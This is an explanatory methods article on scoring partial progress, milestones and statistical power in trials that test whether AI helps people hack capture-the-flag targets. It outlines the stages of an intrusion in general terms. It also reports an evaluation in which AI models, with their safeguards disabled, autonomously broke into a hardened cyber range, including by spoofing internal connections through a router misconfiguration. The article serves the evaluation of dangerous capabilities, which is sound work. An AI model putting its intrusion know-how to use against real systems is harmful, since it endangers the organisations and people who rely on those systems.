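# Partial progress and time to milestone as outcomes in cyber uplift studies

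## Uplift trials, capture-the-flag tasks and what their logs record

A cyber uplift study is an experiment that tests whether access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes people better at offensive hacking, which means breaking into computers and taking control of them. *Uplift* is how much this access changes what people can do. AI developers and governments increasingly use these studies when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards to add.

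Researchers usually count how many participants complete a hacking exercise with the AI and how many do so without it. Very few participants finish hard exercises, so the count then provides little information. Many exercise platforms also log what each participant does, and researchers can use those logs to work out how far each person got, how long each stage took and how efficiently they worked.

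### What an uplift trial compares

The simplest uplift trial compares two groups, called *arms*. People in one arm attempt the tasks with an AI system, and people in the other, the control arm, attempt them without it. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about human uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised controlled trials (RCTs), with a median of 110 participants.

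Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend that the control arm, which works without AI, keep web search, documentation and the other tools people ordinarily use, since removing them would understate what people can do without AI. They also recommend a condition in which the AI attempts the tasks alone. A participant who only copies the model's commands into a terminal may add nothing to what the model could do alone, and a trial that compares only people with and without AI cannot detect that.

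Each participant in an uplift trial has two possible results on a task, Y(1) with AI and Y(0) without it. The participant's uplift is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both results, because a person who has attempted a task cannot come to it fresh again. A trial can estimate the average uplift across participants by subtracting the control arm's average result from the AI arm's. This comparison is fair only if the two arms would have done equally well under the same conditions. Random assignment makes the arms comparable on average, even on unmeasured traits such as patience. In a small trial, chance can still put more of the skilled people in one arm, so some researchers first group participants by experience and then randomise within each group.

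Without random assignment, differences in prior practice can look like an effect of AI. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 entrants in a 24-hour campus contest access to an AI assistant but did not randomly assign them to groups. Among people with little hacking expertise, 91% of those with high AI expertise solved several challenges, while 85% of those with low AI expertise solved one or none. The researchers measured AI expertise by the number of security challenges a person reported having solved with AI, so the people who scored high on it had also had more practice at security challenges.

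Events after randomisation can still distort a trial's results. One of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected far more cheating than in a drug trial, because a control participant with an internet connection can easily open a chatbot. If the AI helps, this cheating makes uplift look smaller than it is. Another practitioner, who worked on a cybersecurity study, noticed that the same model refused more requests after an update, so participants tested months apart would not have received the same assistance.

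### Capture-the-flag tasks and the stages of an intrusion

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to attack real companies, so they commonly use *capture-the-flag tasks* (CTFs) instead. In these hacking exercises, a participant tries to retrieve a secret string of text, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system. The format is appealing in large part because the platform checks the submitted flag, so researchers don't have to judge whether the attack succeeded.

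CTF tasks vary a good deal. The contest that Tang and colleagues ran had 17 challenges, including cryptography puzzles that called for little more than reading a file and writing a short program to solve it. A puzzle of that kind has few intermediate states to observe. The measures of partial progress that matter in uplift studies mostly come from tasks that imitate an intrusion into a computer or a small network, where the work usually runs in this order:

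1. **Finding services.** A networked computer offers services, such as a website or remote login, through numbered ports. The participant runs a scanning program that tries the ports and lists those that answer.
2. **Identifying a weakness.** The participant works out which program and version sits behind each open port, then looks for a known flaw or a careless setting.
3. **Gaining a foothold.** The participant uses the weakness to get in. The *foothold* is the first point at which they can run commands on the target system.
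4. **Escalating privileges.** A foothold often comes with an ordinary account that cannot read protected files. *Privilege escalation* is the move from such an account to one with administrator control.
5. **Taking the flag.** The participant finds the file that holds the flag, reads it and submits the string.

Professional penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, follow much the same path. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the United States standards agency, divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, but notes that many other groupings are acceptable. It also includes a loop from attack back to discovery, because each bit of access exposes more of the network. Some attacks yield administrator control at once and skip the separate stage of escalating privileges. Others take extra steps. *Toolset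 for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2021) studied training games in which players who had broken into one machine copied a login key from it, cracked the key's passphrase and used the key to enter a second machine.

### What a platform can record

Flag submissions are the easiest record to keep and the least informative. Švábenský and colleagues point out that a wrong flag shows that a student did not complete the challenge, but not what the student tried. A correct flag can also mislead. Tang and colleagues checked individual scores by hand and still warn that some flags credited to one person may have come from a team's effort. Other records supply some of the missing information, but each is also incomplete.

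| Record | What it holds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Flag submissions | Each string submitted, usually with the time | All the work before the submission |
| Command log | Commands the participant ran, with times | Often the result of the command; work in a browser or other graphical program |
| Terminal output | The text that commands returned | Whether the participant read or understood it |
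| Keystrokes | Everything typed, including corrections | Mouse actions and the computer's replies |
| Login and process records on the target | Accounts that logged in and programs that started | Work that never reached the target; break-ins that involve no login leave no login record |
| Network captures | Traffic between machines | The content of encrypted traffic; work within a single machine |
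| AI chat transcripts | The participant's questions and the model's replies | What the participant then did; any use of other AI tools |
| Screen recordings | Everything visible on the participant's screen | Nothing visible, but someone must watch or process hours of video to extract events |

Most of this research relies on the *command log*, a timestamped record of the commands a participant ran. The toolset that Švábenský and colleagues built stores the full command, the time, the machine and the folder the participant was working in. They collected 4,439 commands from 50 trainees. Some errors are clear from the command text alone, such as the 14 times a trainee started a network scan without naming a target. Success is harder to detect because the toolset logs each command before it runs, and so captures neither the output nor the code a program returns to signal failure. A well-formed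 attack command therefore looks the same in the log whether or not it worked. The time of the last command also doesn't reliably show when someone stopped, since they may have carried on in a browser.

The events a log captures also depend on which machine is recorded. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) observed 19 or 20 skilled attackers in each of three experiments, over two eight-hour days per person. They recorded keystrokes and command histories on each participant's own attack machine, but could observe the other machines only through network traffic, and a foothold is by definition gained on another machine. In *Battle Ground*, Savin, Asseri and colleagues (2023) had the same difficulty in a one-hour game with ten students, so they added a keylogger to capture commands that players typed into remote systems and a screen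 recorder to capture web searches.

The most direct evidence of a foothold comes from the target itself. IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* (2025) describes an exercise in which the US intelligence research agency gathered nearly every kind of record in the table from 26 participants, including system logs from Linux machines and process records from Windows ones. Even so, some logs did not exist for some machines, and the keystroke files recorded the order of the keys but not when they were pressed. To date an event, researchers need clocks that agree across all the records, which is why Beltz and colleagues synchronised theirs.

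Chat transcripts create a problem specific to uplift trials because only the AI arm produces them. Tang and colleagues collected 2,299 messages from 38 participants, who rejected fewer than 1% of the AI's suggested commands. They often ran its suggestions at once and pasted the result back, with a median gap of 23 seconds, so the transcripts also serve as a partial log of terminal output. If researchers use transcripts to establish that someone reached a certain stage, they will detect progress in the AI arm that they would have missed in the control arm, and part of the apparent uplift will come from the more complete record.

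### Two participants who both fail

Two invented participants, Dana and Omar, attempt the same task with a four-hour limit. The target runs an ordinary website, which is a dead end, and an outdated file-sharing program on an unusual port. The flag is in a file that only an administrator can read.

Dana runs a scan with the default settings, which cover only the most common ports. The scan lists only the website. Dana spends the four hours guessing passwords and testing web forms, runs 210 commands, and never learns that the file-sharing program exists.

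Omar scans every port, finds the program after 50 minutes, and has matched its version to a published flaw by 90 minutes. The attack code fails repeatedly because Omar has set the wrong return address, and it first works at three hours and 50 minutes. This gives Omar an ordinary account on the target, but Omar does not become administrator in the remaining ten minutes.

Neither submits a flag, so both score zero on a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose everyone in the AI arm did as well as Omar and everyone in the control arm did as badly as Dana. The trial would show no flags in either arm and an estimated uplift of zero, even though the AI had moved a whole group from a failed search to a working break-in.

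This is a *floor effect*, the loss of information when nearly everyone scores at the bottom of a measure. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 157 people, run at the research organisation RAND, in which nearly everyone failed the harder tasks with or without AI. Whether a task produces a floor effect also depends on the tools available at the time. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), AI agents that could run commands themselves, using models available in April 2026, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour.

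A floor does particular damage to uplift expressed as a ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing performance with AI by performance without it:

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

If nobody in either arm captures the flag, U is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If one person in the AI arm succeeds and nobody in the control arm does, U is infinite, which they would treat as a warning that the AI has given people an ability they lacked. That interpretation is sound if unaided people cannot do the task, but zero successes in a small control arm are weak evidence that they can't. If each of 20 control participants had a 5% chance of success, the chance that all 20 would fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

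### Three ways to measure the work before the flag

Several practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favoured measuring sub-tasks to keep information that is lost when only the final result is recorded. There are three main ways to do this in intrusion exercises.

Researchers can count the *milestones* a participant reached. A milestone is a defined state on the way to the goal, such as having found the vulnerable service, with a written rule for deciding whether and when the participant reached it. Omar and Dana get different scores on this measure, but it may also count early steps that seldom lead to a completed intrusion.

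*Time to milestone* is the time from a fixed starting point until the participant reaches a given milestone. It can show that AI makes people faster even when the same number of people reach the milestone with and without it. But Dana never reached the foothold, so there is no time to record. An average over only those who reached it compares the people who succeeded in each arm, rather than everyone assigned to it.

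*Command efficiency* is the progress a participant made per command, or the share of their commands that contributed to progress. It can distinguish purposeful work from aimless attempts, but if an AI packs 40 steps into one script, its user will look more efficient than someone who types the steps by hand, even if neither is closer to the flag.

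## How log events are turned into milestones

A command log can run to hundreds of lines, and none is labelled to show when a participant found the vulnerable service or got into the target. Researchers have to decide which moments count as milestones and how to recognise them. These choices affect how far each participant appears to have got, and how quickly.

Much of the practical work on this problem comes from cybersecurity teachers, who wanted to know which students were stuck. An uplift trial can borrow their methods but must apply them more accurately, because missing more footholds in one arm than in the other would make the uplift estimate wrong. A teacher whose software wrongly flags a student as stuck loses only a few minutes.

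### Choosing the states and writing the rules

Good milestones are states, such as having administrator control, rather than activities, such as running a scan, because an activity may achieve nothing. Švábenský and colleagues found 240 uses of a scanning program in their trainees' logs, in games where the first task was to list open ports. A rule that credited every scan would have credited 13 where the trainee had switched port scanning off, 8 where the address was wrong by one digit, and 9 where the address was outside the exercise.

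The same rule would give the two invented participants, Dana and Omar, equal credit because both ran a scan, even though only Omar's listed the vulnerable file-sharing program.

Each milestone needs a written rule, precise enough that two people who apply it to the same logs will reach the same answer. For Dana and Omar's task, the rules might look like this:

| Milestone | Rule | Record that proves it | What the rule must exclude |
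|---|---|---|---|
| Service found | Scan results list the port that the file-sharing program uses | Terminal output on the participant's machine | Scans that miss the port |
| Weakness identified | The participant opens or loads material specific to the published flaw | Command log, browser history | General reading about file sharing |
| Foothold | The target runs a command that the participant sent | Process records on the target | Failed attacks; the target's own background activity |
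| Administrator control | The participant runs a command on the target from an administrator account | Process records on the target | Failed requests for administrator rights |
| Flag taken | The platform accepts the submitted string | Flag submissions | Strings copied from someone else |

"Weakness identified" is the hardest milestone to assign a time to, because a person can recognise a flaw without typing anything. The rule uses the first action that depends on knowing about the flaw, so the recorded time will usually be late. Chat transcripts might show that knowledge sooner, but only in the AI arm, so researchers should not use them to time this milestone.

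Rules also have to cover states that can end and recur. A session on the target may drop after a few seconds, so researchers need to decide whether it must last a minimum time to count. They usually want the first time a participant reached a state, and they should check that no milestone is already met when the exercise starts. They decide separately how much each milestone should add to a score.

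### Matching rules to records and aligning the clocks

For most of the milestones in the table, researchers have to combine records from several machines, because a command log gives the time of an attempt but often doesn't show whether it succeeded.

Švábenský and colleagues record times with up to microsecond precision, but they note that the machines' clocks must be synchronised before a command on one machine can be related to an event on another. *Smart Environment for Adaptive Learning of Cybersecurity Skills* (2023) describes a training platform with its own clock, which records a time and a student identifier for each submitted answer, including wrong ones. Teachers can then match the answers to the shell commands the same student was running.

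If the clocks disagreed, researchers can sometimes repair the times afterwards. They look for an event that both machines recorded, such as a login, and use it to work out how far the target's clock was ahead of the participant's:

corrected time = time on the target's clock − amount by which that clock is ahead

Suppose the target's clock is three minutes slow, which makes the amount −3. A break-in that the target recorded at 58 minutes happened at 61. If the participant launched the attack at 60 minutes, the uncorrected records would put the break-in before the attack that caused it. An impossible order like this is a good sign of a clock error. One shared event is enough to correct a constant error. If one clock also runs faster than the other, researchers need a shared event near the start and another near the end.

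### Detecting milestones automatically

Reading every log by hand is slow, so several groups have written software to find milestones. *Using Terminal Histories to Monitor Student Progress on Hands-on Exercises* (Mirkovic, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes ACSLE, a system that records the commands students type and the output they get back. An instructor writes rules for detecting milestones, each with three parts: the machine, a pattern for the typed command, and a pattern for the output. One example rule is met when a student runs a traffic-recording program on a particular machine and the output does not contain "denied".

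The software compares every line of a student's log with every rule. If all three parts of a rule match, it tags the line as a success. If the typed command matches at least in part but the rest does not, it tags the line as a failed attempt. It treats everything else as unrelated. Including the machine in the rule was useful because some students ran commands on the wrong machine.

Mirkovic and colleagues tried ACSLE on four exercises in three undergraduate classes, with 5 to 11 milestones per exercise. The software processed about 45,800 lines in total and tagged 7% as successes, 16% as failed attempts and 77% as unrelated.

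Many of the log lines tagged as successes were repeats. One exercise, about a type of memory error, had five milestones and usable records from 37 students, so there could be at most 185 first-time successes. The software tagged 1,301 lines as successes. Counting those lines to measure progress would mostly have counted repeats.

The records also had large gaps. ACSLE's first version combined two logging programs and could not always match their entries, which left 53% of lines without a time. Researchers could still tell which milestones a student had reached, but often not when or in what order. For one exercise, they had records from only 17 of 40 students. Some students had collected what they needed and shut down their machines before the researchers could copy the logs.

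That kind of loss would be serious in an uplift trial because people who finish early are the most likely to shut down early. The trial would lose data from its fastest participants, and if AI made people faster, more data would be missing from the AI arm. Mirkovic and colleagues have since changed the software to record the time of every input directly and to keep logs after a student shuts down.

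Mirkovic and colleagues did not report how often ACSLE's tags agreed with a human reading of the same logs. Vinlove, Mache and Weiss (2020), in *Predicting Student Success in Cybersecurity Exercises With a Support Vector Classifier*, used ACSLE's milestones in an introductory exercise and read each log file by hand, but they gave no agreement figure either. They reported 80% accuracy for a model that predicted whether students would reach at least six of the seven milestones. On 20 test cases, it wrongly predicted failure for four students who finished. The 80% figure measures how well the model predicted completion, so it does not show how accurate the milestone tags were.

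Vinlove and colleagues also pointed out that pattern matching is all-or-nothing, so a student who leaves out one option gets no credit. They therefore calculated the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn a student's command into one known to work. Most high-achieving students had small distances. A near miss is good evidence to a teacher that a student understands the task, but it shouldn't count as a milestone in a trial, because an attack command that is almost right gives no access to the target.

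*Evaluating Two Approaches to Assessing Student Progress in Cybersecurity Exercises* (2021) compared two ways of graphing a student's progress, using data from 46 students at two universities. A trainee graph compares the student's commands with a reference solution. A milestone graph shows which milestones the student attempted and reached. Twenty-two instructors interpreted the graphs, and the same student could look better or worse depending on the graph.

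The survey tested how instructors read the graphs, so it does not show whether the software tagged each command correctly. It does suggest that, as a precaution, reviewers who check milestones in trials should all work from the same display, with the original log lines beside it.

### Checking the software against people

The training research provides no error rate that can be reused, so researchers have to measure it in each trial. Reviewers read the full records for a sample of participants and apply the written rules without seeing the software's answers. Ideally, they also don't know which arm each participant was in, which requires removing the AI chats and any other obvious clues.

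The sample must include participants for whom the software detected no foothold, because reviewers who check only detected footholds can find false detections but not missed footholds. Even if reviewers read the logs of 50 such participants and find none that the software missed, the true rate of missed footholds among all such participants could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

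Researchers should report these errors separately for each arm. Suppose 40% of the people in each arm get a foothold, so the AI has no effect. If the software detects 95% of the footholds in the AI arm and 75% in the control arm, the measured rates will be 38% and 30%, a false uplift of eight percentage points. This could happen if AI assistants suggest textbook commands that match the rules while unaided participants improvise. The software could instead miss more footholds in the AI arm if AI tools bundle commands into scripts that don't match the rules.

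Errors that are equally common in both arms do less harm than unequal ones, but they still shrink a real difference. If 50% of the AI arm and 30% of the control arm get a foothold and the software detects 80% of footholds in both, the measured rates will be 40% and 24%, and a true difference of 20 percentage points will appear as 16.

The human reviewers can be wrong too, so at least two should read the same logs independently. Their percentage agreement can be misleadingly high when a milestone is rare. Suppose two reviewers check the logs of 100 participants for a foothold. Both find a foothold for 6 participants, and neither does for 88. Each reviewer also finds a foothold for 3 participants where the other finds none. They agree on 94 of the 100 participants, but on only 6 of the 12 for whom at least one reviewer found a foothold.

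Each reviewer said yes for 9 participants. If they had handed out those answers at random, they would still have agreed 0.09 × 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.91 = 83.6% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.94 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. This is lower than the raw agreement of 0.94, and it reflects a real problem, because the reviewers disagreed about half of the 12 participants for whom at least one of them recorded a foothold. For milestones that both reviewers found, researchers should also report how many minutes apart the two reviewers' times were.

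### One foothold, three recorded times

Even careful reviewers will record different times if they use different definitions. A third invented participant, Lena, attempts the same task as Dana and Omar, on a platform where participants press a button when they get in. At 55 minutes Lena's attack program reports that it has finished, and Lena presses the button, but the connection has already closed. Lena changes a setting and tries again. At 61 minutes the target's records show an open session. Lena then briefly reads a help page, and the first command runs on the target at 63 minutes.

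| Definition of foothold | Recorded time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The participant reports having got in | 55 minutes | People can be mistaken, or forget to report |
| A session opens on the target | 61 minutes | A session may not work, and some break-ins open none |
| The target records the participant's first command | 63 minutes | The participant may have had access for some time before using it |

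The most accurate of the three times is 61 minutes, because Lena could run commands on the target from then on. The first recorded command is stronger proof that she could, though, and it might be the better choice in a trial where participants can get in by several methods and only some open a session.

A difference of a few minutes matters little for one person, but it can bias a trial if researchers define a foothold differently in each arm. If everyone in both arms worked exactly as Lena did, the AI arm would look eight minutes faster if researchers dated its footholds from people's messages telling the assistant they were in, and dated the control arm's from the first recorded command.

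Using one definition for every participant removes that error but may leave a smaller one. An AI assistant can supply the next command as soon as a session opens, while an unaided participant stops to look it up. The first-command definition would then make the AI appear to have sped up the break-in when it had only shortened the pause afterwards. Researchers can check for this by choosing one definition before the trial and repeating the analysis with another.

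### Alternative routes and skipped milestones

Milestone rules usually start from a reference solution, but participants don't have to follow it. ACSLE lets an instructor list several acceptable commands for one milestone, but this helps only with the alternatives the instructor thought of. *Evaluating Two Approaches* notes that its software could mark a correct but unexpected solution as an error. The order of tasks can also vary. *Detecting Unsuccessful Students in Cybersecurity Exercises in Two Different Learning Environments* (2024) used data from two training platforms, one of which let students complete the tasks in any order.

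Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by writing rules that describe the result rather than the method. "The target runs a command that the participant sent" applies equally to someone who exploited a software flaw and someone who guessed a password. Where a rule has to mention methods, researchers can look for participants who reached a late milestone without an earlier one, read their logs without knowing which study arm they were in, and add any valid route they find. They then have to apply the revised rule to every log, because otherwise only the participants whose logs they read would benefit from the correction.

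Participants sometimes really do skip a milestone. Švábenský and colleagues expected trainees to search for suitable attack code before selecting it, but some selected the right code immediately, which the researchers took as a sign of earlier knowledge or outside help. An AI assistant could easily produce the same pattern by naming the right code in its first answer, so participants in the AI arm may skip more milestones than those in the control arm.

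A simple count of observed milestones can give the same score to a participant who completed the task and one who did not. Suppose one participant takes advice from an AI, gets administrator control in a single move and submits the flag. The logs show three milestones: foothold, administrator control and flag. Another participant, working without AI, also reaches three milestones by finding the service, identifying the weakness and gaining a foothold, but then runs out of time.

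Ranking people by the furthest milestone they reached would separate them, with the first at five and the second at three, but it also counts every earlier milestone as reached, including some the participant may have skipped. For example, someone who guessed a password may have taken the flag without learning about the published flaw.

A more defensible rule is to credit a skipped milestone only if a later one logically requires it. For example, administrator control requires the ability to run commands on the target, so it implies a foothold. It doesn't imply that the participant identified a particular flaw, so researchers could record that milestone as "not needed on this route" and leave it out of the comparison. For a credited milestone, the log gives only the latest time the participant could have reached it. If the first evidence of any access is administrator control at 90 minutes,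 the foothold came at 90 minutes or earlier.

### Work that leaves no command

A participant who attacks a website through a browser may make substantial progress without typing a shell command. Software that reads only the command log can't distinguish this participant from an inactive one. Records on the target can supply much of the missing information, because a web server can log requests from any program, and process records can show a new command however the participant triggered it.

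Participants also do work that doesn't involve the target, so the target's logs don't record it. If a participant reads about the flaw on a web page, only browser history or a screen recording will show it. Where neither exists, researchers should record the milestone as unknown, because recording it as not reached would treat missing evidence as a failure by the participant.

AI agents that run commands themselves create a less obvious gap in the logs. The toolset from Švábenský and colleagues records a command when someone enters it at the prompt in Bash, a standard Linux command shell, so running a script of 40 commands adds only one line to the log. An agent that starts programs without opening an interactive shell may leave no record. The AI arm of a trial could therefore do more work and still have fewer log entries.

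One of the two loggers in ACSLE's first version worked at a lower level and recorded requests to the operating system to start a program. This type of logger can capture the programs that a script or agent launches. It misses commands that the shell carries out itself, such as changing folder, but few milestones depend on those. It is probably the better choice for a trial that allows agents, and researchers should test it with the actual agent before the trial starts.

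### Milestones shown to participants as questions

Researchers can avoid many of these detection problems by asking participants what they found. For example, the platform might display the question "Which port does the file-sharing program use?" and record the time of the correct answer. This works whether the participant used a browser, a terminal or an AI agent, and nobody has to interpret a log. A run of wrong answers suggests that the participant is guessing.

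But the question is also a hint. Dana would have learned from it in the first minute that the file-sharing program existed. Questions about later stages can reveal even more, because a person who reads all of them at the start can work out most of the route.

The effect of such hints on the measured uplift is hard to predict. They might reduce it by giving the control arm guidance that otherwise only the AI would have provided. They might also increase it, because participants who wouldn't have known what to ask a chatbot could paste in the clearly written question. In either case, the trial no longer measures whether people can find their own way through an intrusion, which is a large part of what makes real intrusions difficult.

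Training platforms often guide students on purpose. Both platforms in *Detecting Unsuccessful Students* divided exercises into set tasks, and one also offered step-by-step solutions. Progress on such an exercise is weak evidence about what the same person would do if given only a target and a goal.

Researchers who want the convenience of questions can make them less revealing. Every half hour, the platform could show all participants the same general question, such as "What access do you have now?", which doesn't give away the next step. Researchers could also save the detailed questions for the end, although participants may then misremember when they reached each stage. In a larger trial, they could randomly assign half of each arm to see the milestone questions and half to work without them, to measure how much the questions change the result.

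### A range with no planted attack path

All of these methods depend on researchers knowing roughly how a successful attack will go. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, could assume this for its earlier cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks, because its experts had arranged the vulnerabilities in a sequence. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one of these ranges, The Last Ones, as a chain of 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. An evaluator can record where along that chain an AI agent stops.

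The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) introduced Zero Energy, a cyber range with no deliberately planted attack route. AISI built a small company network with strong defences, had its security design reviewed, and tested whether AI models could find a way in by themselves. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the network had three separately managed Windows sections, for corporate work, management and research. The models' objective was to recover a scrambled form of the administrator password for the research section, and AISI gave them no intermediate steps.

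*OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. AISI tested AI models working alone, so the results do not measure uplift for human attackers, but a trial that put people on a similar range would have the same scoring problem.

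If an evaluator had written milestones for Zero Energy from the network plan, a run could have achieved the final objective without meeting the first milestone. The obvious first milestone would be to take over a machine on the outer edge of the network, since an attacker should have to do this before reaching the protected systems inside. But the range's router had a configuration error, and Help Net Security quotes AISI's explanation that a model could disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach the internal systems without compromising the outer machines.

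The same error shows why researchers need to check the starting state. AISI acknowledged that it had unintentionally started the models from a position of "assumed compromise", with extra access to internal systems but no login credentials. A milestone such as "can reach the internal network" might therefore have been met, or nearly met, before the model did anything. In the next version, AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

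Rules that search the logs for known tools by name would also have had trouble, because they cannot recognise a tool that a model has just written. AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

Without milestones, though, the evaluator has only a yes-or-no result. Every GPT-5.6 Sol run scores zero, whether the model nearly succeeded or never got past its first idea. This is the floor effect again, on a task where a list of expected steps is least reliable.

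Some milestones would still apply if an attacker took an unexpected route. An evaluator could record when an attacker first runs a command on any machine in each section of the network, first obtains a working login, and first gains administrator control anywhere. These matter to a defender regardless of the method used, and the evaluator could confirm most of them from records on the machines. However, they are coarse, and an attacker might still reach the objective without meeting all of them.

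Reviewers could instead read the logs afterwards and work out which discoveries made each success possible. This would capture routes that nobody foresaw, but it would be slow, since the median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours. Knowing the outcome could also bias the choice of milestones. Reviewers who study only successful runs will tend to count the steps in those runs as progress, and may give no credit to a participant who was well along a different route when time ran out. To limit this bias in an uplift trial, researchers could choose the milestones using a random sample of logs from both arms, including failures, with the arm labels removed, and then apply them unchanged to the remaining participants.

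## How scoring partial progress changes statistical power

After recording when each participant reached each milestone, researchers have to turn those records into an outcome they can compare between arms. The right score can reduce the number of participants a trial needs by a factor of almost five. The same score can also lead a trial to report uplift when AI produced no extra break-ins. Both effects occur because most of the information in such a score comes from the early milestones, which many people reach.

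### Why flags alone need a large trial

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly plan for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. If AI had no effect, 5% of trials would still show a statistically significant difference in one direction or the other.

Suppose 5% of control participants capture the flag and AI raises this to 10%. With 90 people in each arm, researchers would expect 4.5 flags without AI and 9 with it. But chance alone would typically shift the gap between the arms by about 3.5 flags, so an expected gap of 4.5 is hard to distinguish from luck. A trial of this size would detect the doubling only about a quarter of the time.

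Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, p₀ is the proportion who succeed without AI, and p₁ is the proportion who succeed with it. The two z values come from the normal distribution. For a two-sided 5% test z_α is 1.96, and for 80% power z_β is 0.84, so the squared sum is about 7.85. With the flag rates above:

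n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² = 432 people per arm

The sample is so large because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two groups' success rates, and when success is rare, that difference is small even if AI doubles the rate. If AI raised the success rate from 40% to 80%, 20 people per arm would be enough.

The power calculation also depends on a guess about how many people in the control arm will succeed, and researchers often guess too high. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus. The researchers expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core sequence, so they planned for about 75 people per arm. Only 6.6% of the control arm and 5.2% of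 the AI arm completed it. They later calculated that, with so few completions, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion.

A hacking trial could easily have the same problem. If the control arm's flag rate were 2% instead of 5%, and AI improved the odds by the same factor, the required sample would rise from 432 to about 1,025 per arm.

### Four ways to score the same people

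Now suppose the task has four milestones that everyone reaches in the same order, and that AI multiplies the odds of reaching each one by 2.11. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 5% chance is odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 2.11 gives 0.111, which is a 10% chance. The University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* does this conversion in one step, where OR is the odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds:

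p₁ = OR × p₀ / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀)

Applying it to all four milestones gives the rates below. The last column shows how many people a trial would need if it tested only that milestone.

| Milestone | Reached without AI | Reached with AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services found | 80% | 89.4% | 226 |
| Weakness identified | 50% | 67.8% | 116 |
| Foothold | 20% | 34.5% | 144 |
| Flag | 5% | 10.0% | 432 |

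The simplest way to combine the milestones is to count them. Control participants would reach 1.55 milestones on average and AI users 2.02, and comparing these averages requires about 91 people per arm. A count gives every milestone the same weight, so it assumes that finding the services matters as much as capturing the flag, which few security experts would accept.

With an ordered scale, researchers rank each person by the furthest milestone they reached, from none to the flag, and analyze only the ranks. This assumes that a foothold is further along than an identified weakness, but doesn't assume how much further. In this example, nobody skips a milestone, so each person's rank always matches the number of milestones they reached.

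Researchers who think later milestones matter more can use a weighted sum, such as 5 points for finding the services, 10 for the weakness, 25 for the foothold and 60 for the flag. This assumes that the ratios between the weights are right, so that one extra flag is worth 12 extra discoveries of the services. These weights raise the required sample to about 132 per arm, because the rare flags produce most of the variation in the score.

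Finally, researchers can test each milestone separately. They then don't have to decide how much each milestone is worth relative to the others, and readers can see which milestones AI helped people reach. But four tests give four chances of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Because results on different milestones tend to be correlated, the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With the resulting threshold of 1.25%, testing "weakness identified" requires 164 people per arm instead of 116, and testing the flag requires 614.

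### Whitehead's formula for an ordered scale

To plan a trial with an ordered outcome, researchers often use a formula that the statistician John Whitehead published in 1993. Julious, Campbell and colleagues (2000), in *Sample sizes for cancer trials*, give it in this form:

N = 12 × (z_α + z_β)² / [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σ p̄ᵢ³)]

N is the total number of people in both arms. Some papers use 6 instead of 12, which gives the number in each arm. The z values are the same as before, and ln OR is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. Each p̄ᵢ is the proportion of people expected to finish in category i, averaged over the two arms, and Σ sums the cubes of these proportions over all categories.

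The categories are the furthest milestones people reached, so the share in each is the rate for that milestone in the previous table minus the rate for the next one. For example, 50% of the control arm identify the weakness and 20% go on to a foothold, so 30% stop at the weakness.

| Furthest milestone | Without AI | With AI | Average | Average cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 0.0036 |
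| Services found | 30% | 21.6% | 25.8% | 0.0171 |
| Weakness identified | 30% | 33.3% | 31.7% | 0.0317 |
| Foothold | 15% | 24.5% | 19.8% | 0.0077 |
| Flag | 5% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0.0004 |

The cubes add up to about 0.061, and ln 2.11 is 0.747:

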